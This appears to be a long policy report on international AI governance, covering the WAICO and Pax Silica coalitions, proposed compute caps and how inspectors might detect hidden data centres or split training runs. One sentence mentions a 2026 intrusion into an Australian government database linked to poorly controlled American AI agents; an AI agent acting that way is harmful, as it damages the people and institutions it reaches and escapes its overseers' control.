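A US–China deal on AI would leave out the other 191 members of the UN, many of which have already joined a coalition led by one of the two countries. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. Neither coalition limits what its members may build, but together they include most of the countries whose cooperation a two-power deal would need.

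### China's organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Eight more signed within about two weeks, though most reports still give the number as 29. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 signatories, including 29 in Asia or Africa. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are on the list, but India and the EU member states are not. By November there were 38 signatories, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

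Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. The organization deals only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, align technical standards and encourage open-source development. Its Council, on which every member sits, seeks consensus first but can then decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, so China would have no veto. If the 29 original signatories were the only members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 votes could carry a decision.

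Members will pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. China will probably have far more influence than its single vote gives it, because it has the most to offer. Xi Jinping has promised that China will fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes and cooperation centres, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

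The WAICO agreement is a treaty, but it takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature was the first to approve it, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). WAICO could therefore start work with three members, and two of them would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that it would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

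Even in force, the treaty would mainly require members to pay their share. In July Xinhua reported that joining would not put unnecessary limits on any country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

WAICO's official functions include promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI, and Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, but it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Neither organisation regulates AI, so any competition between them is over who trains officials, supplies equipment and shapes standards. Governments want this help from the UN, which still has no fund to pay for it. If WAICO provides it, poorer countries will gain support the UN has not given them, and may adopt Chinese standards in the process. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could also write principles that later UN talks would have to take into account. This is speculative, but WAICO's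 38 signatories already make up about a fifth of the General Assembly.

### America's coalition

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). India joined in February. The EU joined in June to help make its chip supply more secure, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Kazakhstan has joined both coalitions, so they are not yet exclusive blocs.

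The *Pax Silica Declaration* fits on two pages and creates no duties. Its signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend" cooperation on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models, but set no amounts, deadlines or penalties. The passage most likely to matter concerns "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which in practice would largely mean export controls and checks on foreign investment. The text does not mention China or any limits on dangerous AI.

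In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a second text, a statement on AI that favours growth over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The American government has also offered grants of $1 million to $50 million under Pax Silica. Tanner and colleagues describe one project that would track shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. It is meant to speed up trade, but the records might also show where advanced chips end up.

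Pax Silica's membership matters more than its text. Some commentators call it a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). At the June summit, US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said that no single country controls every part of the AI supply chain (Focus Taiwan, 2026). That is why Washington wants partners and why a deal with Beijing would also need them.

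| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | China | United States |
| Signatories | 38 by November 2026 | 25 by August 2026 |
| Legal form | Treaty, in force after three ratifications | Political commitment |
| Joining | Open to any state, with the Council's approval | No procedure in the declaration |
| Money | Members' contributions, donations, project revenue | American grants |
| Limits on AI development | None | None |

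### Summits, the G7 and a European treaty

Companies made the most specific promises at the AI summits that began at Bletchley in 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Nobody can penalise a company that breaks this promise. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

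The G7, a group of seven large democracies, runs a voluntary scheme under which AI developers report how they manage risks. In June 2026, its leaders had lunch with AI executives in Évian, France, and called for better protection of children online. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders did not mention the newly updated reporting scheme in their texts.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States signed under President Biden. Parties must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the treaty leaves out national defence and most research and development, so it would hardly affect the training of frontier models.

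The EU's AI Act has more force than any of these texts. It requires developers of the most capable models sold in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. American and Chinese companies can avoid it only by giving up European customers.

### Open-weight models already in circulation

A US–China deal could restrict new open-weight models, since companies in the two countries publish most of the leading ones, but it could not recall existing copies. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model takes up about 600 gigabytes and fits on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which has more than 1,100 gigabytes of memory. Anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars for such a server can run the model without Moonshot's knowledge.

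Open-weight models are spreading quickly. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 matches the top American models. That may overstate its abilities, but even a gap of several months leaves little time to prepare for a dangerous capability before anyone can download it.

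To keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, the two governments would therefore have to restrict the release of models as well as their training. This would hurt other countries most. Chatham House points out that many of them have to choose between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. A two-power ban on releases could take away the Chinese option. China would also lose one of its main attractions for WAICO's members.

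### Suppliers in four places

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, depends on suppliers elsewhere. South Korea's SK Hynix shipped about 62 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run fast, in the second quarter of 2025. Japan's Tokyo Electron has about 90 percent of the market for machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. China accounted for about a third of ASML's total machine sales in 2025, and the company expected that share to fall to around a fifth in 2026.

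If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit how many chips their companies could use, chip suppliers could sell more to everyone else. The two governments would also need production and sales records to know where new chips went. Asking Taiwan's government for those records would be awkward, because China claims the island and would not want to sign a text that treated it as a state. Taiwan has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but endorsed its principles in a separate joint statement. An arrangement with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might be easier than one with the government.

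The United States could probably pressure the suppliers into joining, since many of their products use American technology. ASML has been unable to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and the restrictions expanded to some older machines in 2023, according to Asia Times (2026). But Beijing has good reason to distrust a system in which its rival controls the supply. It might accept a deal more easily if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had their own seats and duties under it.

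### Developers elsewhere

Other countries produced only 13 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, but some are investing heavily. In September 2025 the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. A month later Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 AI chips to South Korea's government and four company groups there. The United Arab Emirates is building a data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, the first 200 megawatts of which were expected in 2026.

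American law would still apply to some of this activity. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company, and the US government can attach conditions to the chips it lets Gulf states buy. China could also try to control its companies abroad, some of which train models in South-East Asian data centres. At first, a two-power deal would probably cover nearly all frontier training.

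A two-power deal would cover less over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could match today's best models in about 27 months without buying more chips. A limit in only two countries would also give companies a reason to train elsewhere.

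### Two states writing rules for everyone

Other countries would have no vote on a bilateral deal but might have to accept its terms, because the United States and China could withhold chips or models from countries that refused. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models showed that even American allies have little protection against this. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said in January that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the largest cloud companies.

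Developing countries also fear that safety rules will keep them behind. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council against denying technology in the name of safety, which Roytburg took as a criticism of American chip controls. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, accuses Washington of using its talks with Beijing to lock other nations into permanent disadvantage, and says China wants a fairer system. But China would also have agreed to any rules that came out of those talks.

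Defenders of a two-power deal can reply that everyone gains when the risk falls. The Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced radioactive fallout in countries that had no part in the Moscow talks. Better control of American AI agents might have prevented the 2026 intrusion into an Australian government database without any sacrifice by Australia. A country with no frontier developers loses little if the two leaders slow down, though it has to wait longer for better models.

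This reply works well for limits the two powers place on themselves, but much less well for limits on what others can obtain. A ban on publishing open-weight models would make terrorist attacks less likely, but it would also deprive hospitals and companies in poorer countries of cheap tools. If Verdier is right, great powers agree most easily on limits of this second kind, so Washington and Beijing may start with the deals that other countries have most reason to resent.

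### How the Montreal Protocol drew outsiders in

The 1987 Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. A few industrial countries produced most CFCs, but a treaty among only those countries would have failed if production had moved elsewhere.

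Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It could take effect only when at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Parties then had a year to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Parties could exempt an outsider that proved it was meeting the limits.

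Trade restrictions alone did not persuade China and India to join the Montreal Protocol, because they had large markets of their own and expected to need many more refrigerators. In 1990 the richer parties agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits and half the seats on the committee that runs the fund.

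Every UN member has now joined, and the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Some producers cheated. In 2018 researchers found from air samples, without entering a factory, that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

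The United States and China later helped extend the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which manufacturers had adopted to replace CFCs. These chemicals spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In June 2013 Obama and Xi agreed to work together to reduce them through the protocol, and in 2016 all its parties adopted binding cuts in Kigali, Rwanda. Rich countries must cut their use by 85 percent by 2036, and China by 80 percent by 2045. Europe and several island states had also pushed for the cuts, but the two presidents' political commitment helped produce a multilateral treaty that limits both of their countries. This counts against the prediction that they would use this combination mainly to restrain others.

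### What carries over to AI

AI shares the features that made the trade restrictions workable. Frontier training depends on advanced chips, a physical product that few companies can make, and most countries would suffer if they lost access to them. A treaty could reserve these chips and cloud services for states that accept its safety rules. The EU similarly makes access to its market conditional on following its rules.

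Trade restrictions would do little against open-weight models, because people can download them without going through customs. Governments also cannot detect a secret training run by sampling the air, as they can with CFC emissions. CFCs had substitutes that worked just as well for refrigeration, and some CFC manufacturers could profit from selling them, but nobody has a safer substitute that does everything a frontier model does. CFCs also gave armies no important advantage, so governments could give them up without falling behind a rival.

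Paying poorer countries to take part in an AI agreement would cost more than it has under the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's fund has approved projects worth more than $4 billion since 1991, while Meta arranged $27 billion of financing for a single data centre campus in Louisiana in October 2025. A fund could pay for training, safety testing and a share of existing computing power, but it could not give every country a frontier developer.

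Access to chips would also be an odd reward for accepting limits while the United States denies China the best ones. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could escape the trade restrictions by accepting the limits, but the United States has not offered China any such exchange. Pax Silica includes most of the countries that could restrict supplies, and WAICO could become a way to pay for access, but neither requires states to meet a safety rule in return.

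## Proposed limits on AI training, and who could verify them

Several researchers and one chief executive have proposed the kind of safety rules that Pax Silica and WAICO lack. Treaty drafts usually limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. For scale, Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 66 followed by 24 zeros.

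*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that bans training above an agreed amount of compute and commits its parties to negotiating an international agency to enforce the ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. MIRI is an American group that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked for slower progress without a fixed cap.

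| | International agency | US–China-led treaty | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Any state | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible | American companies, then other democracies, then China if possible |
| Threshold | Licence above 10²⁵ operations, ban above 10²⁷ | Approval above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| Inspector | The agency | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | Private evaluators inside each company |
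| Penalty | Left to later negotiations | From sanctions up to military strikes | Whatever American law provides |

The thresholds in the agency column come from *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan by Miotti and others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares that plan with seven other proposals.

### An agency modelled on the IAEA

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA. Secretary-General Guterres supported the idea a few weeks later. *A Narrow Path* proposes that developers get approval before starting a large training run, that inspectors visit data centres, and that the authorities be able to shut down the chips.

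The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to concentrate on the two strongest states, the United States and China. If it also reported violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, either country could veto any response. Such an agency could probably hold France or the United Arab Emirates to a limit more easily than it could the United States or China.

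### The treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China control from the start. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and either can overrule the technical body that coordinates inspections. Other states can join the treaty, but they get a seat on the council only if both countries agree.

The cap is very strict, at about a sixty-sixth of GPT-5's estimated training compute, and would have outlawed the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of compute can achieve. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval in advance. People could keep using existing models.

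Governments would also have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility within 120 days. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft's rules for challenge inspections are weak. The host must grant access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council approves the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a suspected state cannot block an inspection on its own. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by letting the United States and China each run their own intelligence effort and see everything the technical body learns.

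The draft treaty would allow a party, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centres if it had credible evidence that someone was using them to try to build superintelligence, even in a country that had not joined. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would count a training run as one. Without the Security Council's approval, bombing a data centre in a country outside the treaty would probably be illegal, and a treaty that country had not signed could not make it legal.

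Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this treaty, and outline stages towards it. An early stage includes secure lines between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of major training runs. The incident channel that the two governments have announced would fit this stage, but neither has offered to give notice of its companies' training runs.

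### Slowing down without a cap

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, and it named no threshold, inspector or penalty. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague.

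The signatories work for competing companies, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that none of these companies could risk slowing down alone. The same problem exists between countries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that when US Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

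In September, Amodei went further than the letter. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, who would have the same kind of access as employees and would report safety incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree to limit the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation to require such evaluators and set speed limits, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

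Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the September plan. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

China has a stronger reason to object. Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and he would keep the export controls on chips. China would be slowing down while the United States stayed ahead, much like the Soviet Union under the Baruch Plan. China also has no reason to rely on private American evaluators. The plan could still make American models safer without China's agreement.

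### Counting the chips

An international cap on AI training depends first on knowing where the chips are. New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because few companies make them and the memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's own chip factories would be harder for foreigners to monitor.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest through sales records, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still recommends focusing on chips, because rogue data centres appear hard to detect.

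*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to verify where a chip is, who uses it and for what, all of which the United States could introduce within about a year. For example, a chip can reply to a signal from a server whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. The paper is mainly about export controls, but the same checks could help monitor an agreement.

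### Finding hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs a cooling plant that is conspicuously large for a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below that. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

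These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out the existence of even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images with suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites, but warns that an underwater data centre with good security could still go undetected.

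Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about as much power as 20 American households. The chips also run day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. In British Columbia, the electricity company used similar methods to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. It compared the power entering parts of the grid with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each illegal cannabis site used about as much power as 16 H100s.

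This method works well for a government policing its own companies, but much less well against a government that is cheating, because it can withhold or falsify the records. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors who have found a data centre need to know whether it is training new models or running existing ones. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running models does. Inspectors could therefore install slow cables between groups of chips, so that the chips could run models but not train large ones.

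To let inspectors check an approved training run, the developer would declare its code, data and total compute, and save copies of the model as training progressed. Inspectors could choose two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them. If they got nearly the same result, that part of the declaration would probably be true. They would also have to account for every other chip in the building, because the developer could use those chips for an undeclared run.

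Repeating a training run to verify it requires a computer that both sides trust, and the United States and China would struggle to agree on one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording the data that passes in and out of a cluster, which would give investigators raw evidence of what the cluster was used for.

Chips could eventually monitor their own use. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state, though weaker ones could be ready within months. Until then, they want inspectors permanently on site and the power switched off wherever inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. Existing technology makes this feasible, but it would give foreigners long-term access to some of a country's most valuable buildings. The draft therefore allows foreign inspectors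 less physical access to sensitive sites. These would probably include military data centres, where a government would be most likely to cheat.

### Asking the researchers

People may reveal what satellites and meters miss, as defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme did. The MIRI draft would therefore offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and allow American and Chinese officials to interview AI researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

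Interviews are especially important for the draft's ban on research into more efficient training methods, since a few people with ordinary computers might discover one without any chip inspector noticing. However, the draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview, and a scientist working on a secret state project is unlikely to admit it in front of an official from that state.

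### A worked example: a cap of 10²⁷ operations

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, as *A Narrow Path* proposes. An H100 running at half its theoretical speed for low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Reaching the cap therefore takes

10²⁷ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹² chip-seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 11.6 million chip-days. With 20,000 chips, the run would take 579 days. Parshall similarly estimates that a run of about two years would need roughly 20,000 chips, and calculates that they would draw 32 megawatts.

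The table compares this cap with the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. The last column assumes no deliberate concealment.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Time to reach 10²⁴ | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 317 years | 116 days | Nothing distinctive |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 12 days | Cooling like a hotel's |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 28 hours | A large cooling plant |
| 100,000 | 116 days | 3 hours | A site that is hard to hide |

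Satellites could help a great deal to enforce the higher cap, but a computing cluster in a shipping container could exceed the MIRI limit in four months. That limit could work only if governments had accounted for nearly all the chips.

Suppose the developer hides its 20,000 chips at a factory whose own power use masks theirs. Parshall finds about fifty industrial sites in the United States that use enough electricity to do this. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, or 40 over two years. If the council approved them all and inspectors chose sites at random without repeating any, they would have an 80 percent chance of visiting the right factory in that time.

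The developer could instead split the run among 100 sites with 200 chips each. Many more buildings could hide a cluster of that size. If there were 10,000 of them, each secret site would have a 0.4 percent chance of receiving one of the 40 inspections. The chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰⁰ = 33 percent.

Splitting the training run cuts the chance of detection from 80 to 33 percent. But inspectors could raise it to 95 percent by visiting only 300 of the 10,000 buildings, because they have to find just one site. A government could easily do this on its own territory. Parshall thinks that many scenarios would require about as many inspections as American workplace safety officials carry out each year, which is roughly 30,000.

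These calculations leave out tip-offs and electricity records, which would help the inspectors. They also assume that an inspector who finds 200 chips can prove what they are for. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that this is not certain. But splitting a run wastes computing power, and Rahman finds that this waste rises steeply for very large runs. The waste is a much smaller obstacle near 10²⁴ operations.

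Better algorithms weaken the cap further, because they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If 20,000 chips can train a model in 579 days now, about 6,700 could train an equally capable one in the same time after a year, and 740 after three years. The number would fall below 10,000, roughly the limit for satellite detection, in less than eight months. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ within about six years.

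This explains why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training, but it also supports the sceptics. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses an argument by the scholar Mueller that governing AI compute would require controlling distributed computing as a whole, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper accepts that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, agree that detection is becoming harder but think export controls would remain useful. Export controls work against a country that has to import its chips, so they will matter less as China makes more of its own.

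### When civilian and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states can limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. They note that all modern arms control agreements cover something with at least some civilian value, so civilian value alone cannot explain why some technologies are hard to limit. They argue that the difference depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

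States can check compliance from a distance when a technology's military and civilian uses look different, but they need closer inspections when the uses look alike. Those inspections are fairly safe if the technology is confined to a few separate sites. If it is widespread, inspectors will also see a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. Limits are therefore hardest to establish when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reveals too much. This extends Coe and Vaynman's argument about monitoring by identifying the technologies most likely to have this problem.

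Limits on military use of AI are clearly among the hardest to verify. The same model can summarise hospital records or intelligence reports, and the same chips can run it for either purpose. An inspector checking that an army was not using AI to choose targets would have to see the army's software and much of its intelligence.

A cap on training partly avoids the problem of separating military from civilian training, because it bans very large runs whatever their purpose. The Baruch Plan had the same advantage. But a general ban also gives up the civilian benefits, so the MIRI draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Inspectors would then have to check that an exempt medical model was really medical.

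Integration also makes data centres hard to inspect, since a single building may serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies. Moving the largest training clusters into separate buildings would let inspectors examine them without seeing other customers' work. On Vaynman and Volpe's theory, a cap that affects only a few huge sites has a reasonable chance of success, but a lower one that affects thousands of ordinary businesses does not. As better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training, a cap must be set lower to remain useful, which brings more of those businesses under it.

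### Inspectors from the rival or from the UN

Washington and Beijing would each trust their own inspectors most, and the MIRI draft gives both countries a place at every approved training site. Other governments might not trust either side's findings. In early 2003 UN nuclear inspectors reported that they had found no evidence of a revived weapons programme in Iraq, while American officials wrongly insisted there was one. A third state deciding whether to join sanctions over an alleged secret training run would have good reason to want a neutral report.

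A UN agency could also, in principle, protect secrets better. An American company would probably rather show its training code to a Swiss official than to a Chinese one, and the agency could report whether a site complied without revealing what its staff saw. But an agency with staff from many countries might leak, and the United States and China would have to accept its conclusions without seeing all the evidence. The MIRI draft requires its technical body to give the US and Chinese governments everything it learns, so using neutral inspectors would do little to protect secrets.

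Inspectors from the rival state could alert their own government within hours, while an international agency might need its board to meet before formally accusing a member. Speed matters under a low cap because 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. A challenge inspection with 24 hours' notice could easily come too late. Permanent inspectors of any nationality could report a violation during the training run, so their access to the site would matter more than who employed them.

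The UN agency's clearest advantage is in third states. A purely bilateral treaty would give American and Chinese inspectors no right to enter a data centre in France or Malaysia. The MIRI draft would give them that right in every country that joined, and a French company would need written approval from both the Americans and the Chinese for a medium-sized training run. Many governments would find UN staff easier to accept than American or Chinese inspectors. Taiwan is a useful precedent because it is not a UN member, yet the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

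States can also combine mutual inspections with checks by an international agency. Brazil and Argentina, which had run secret nuclear programmes, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's plants, and the IAEA also makes its own checks in both countries. The system has lasted for more than thirty years. The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres in the same way, with a UN agency checking both and covering everyone else. But Brazil and Argentina had little to fear from each other's inspectors because they had returned to civilian rule and wanted to end their nuclear rivalry, whereas the United States and China still want to win in AI.
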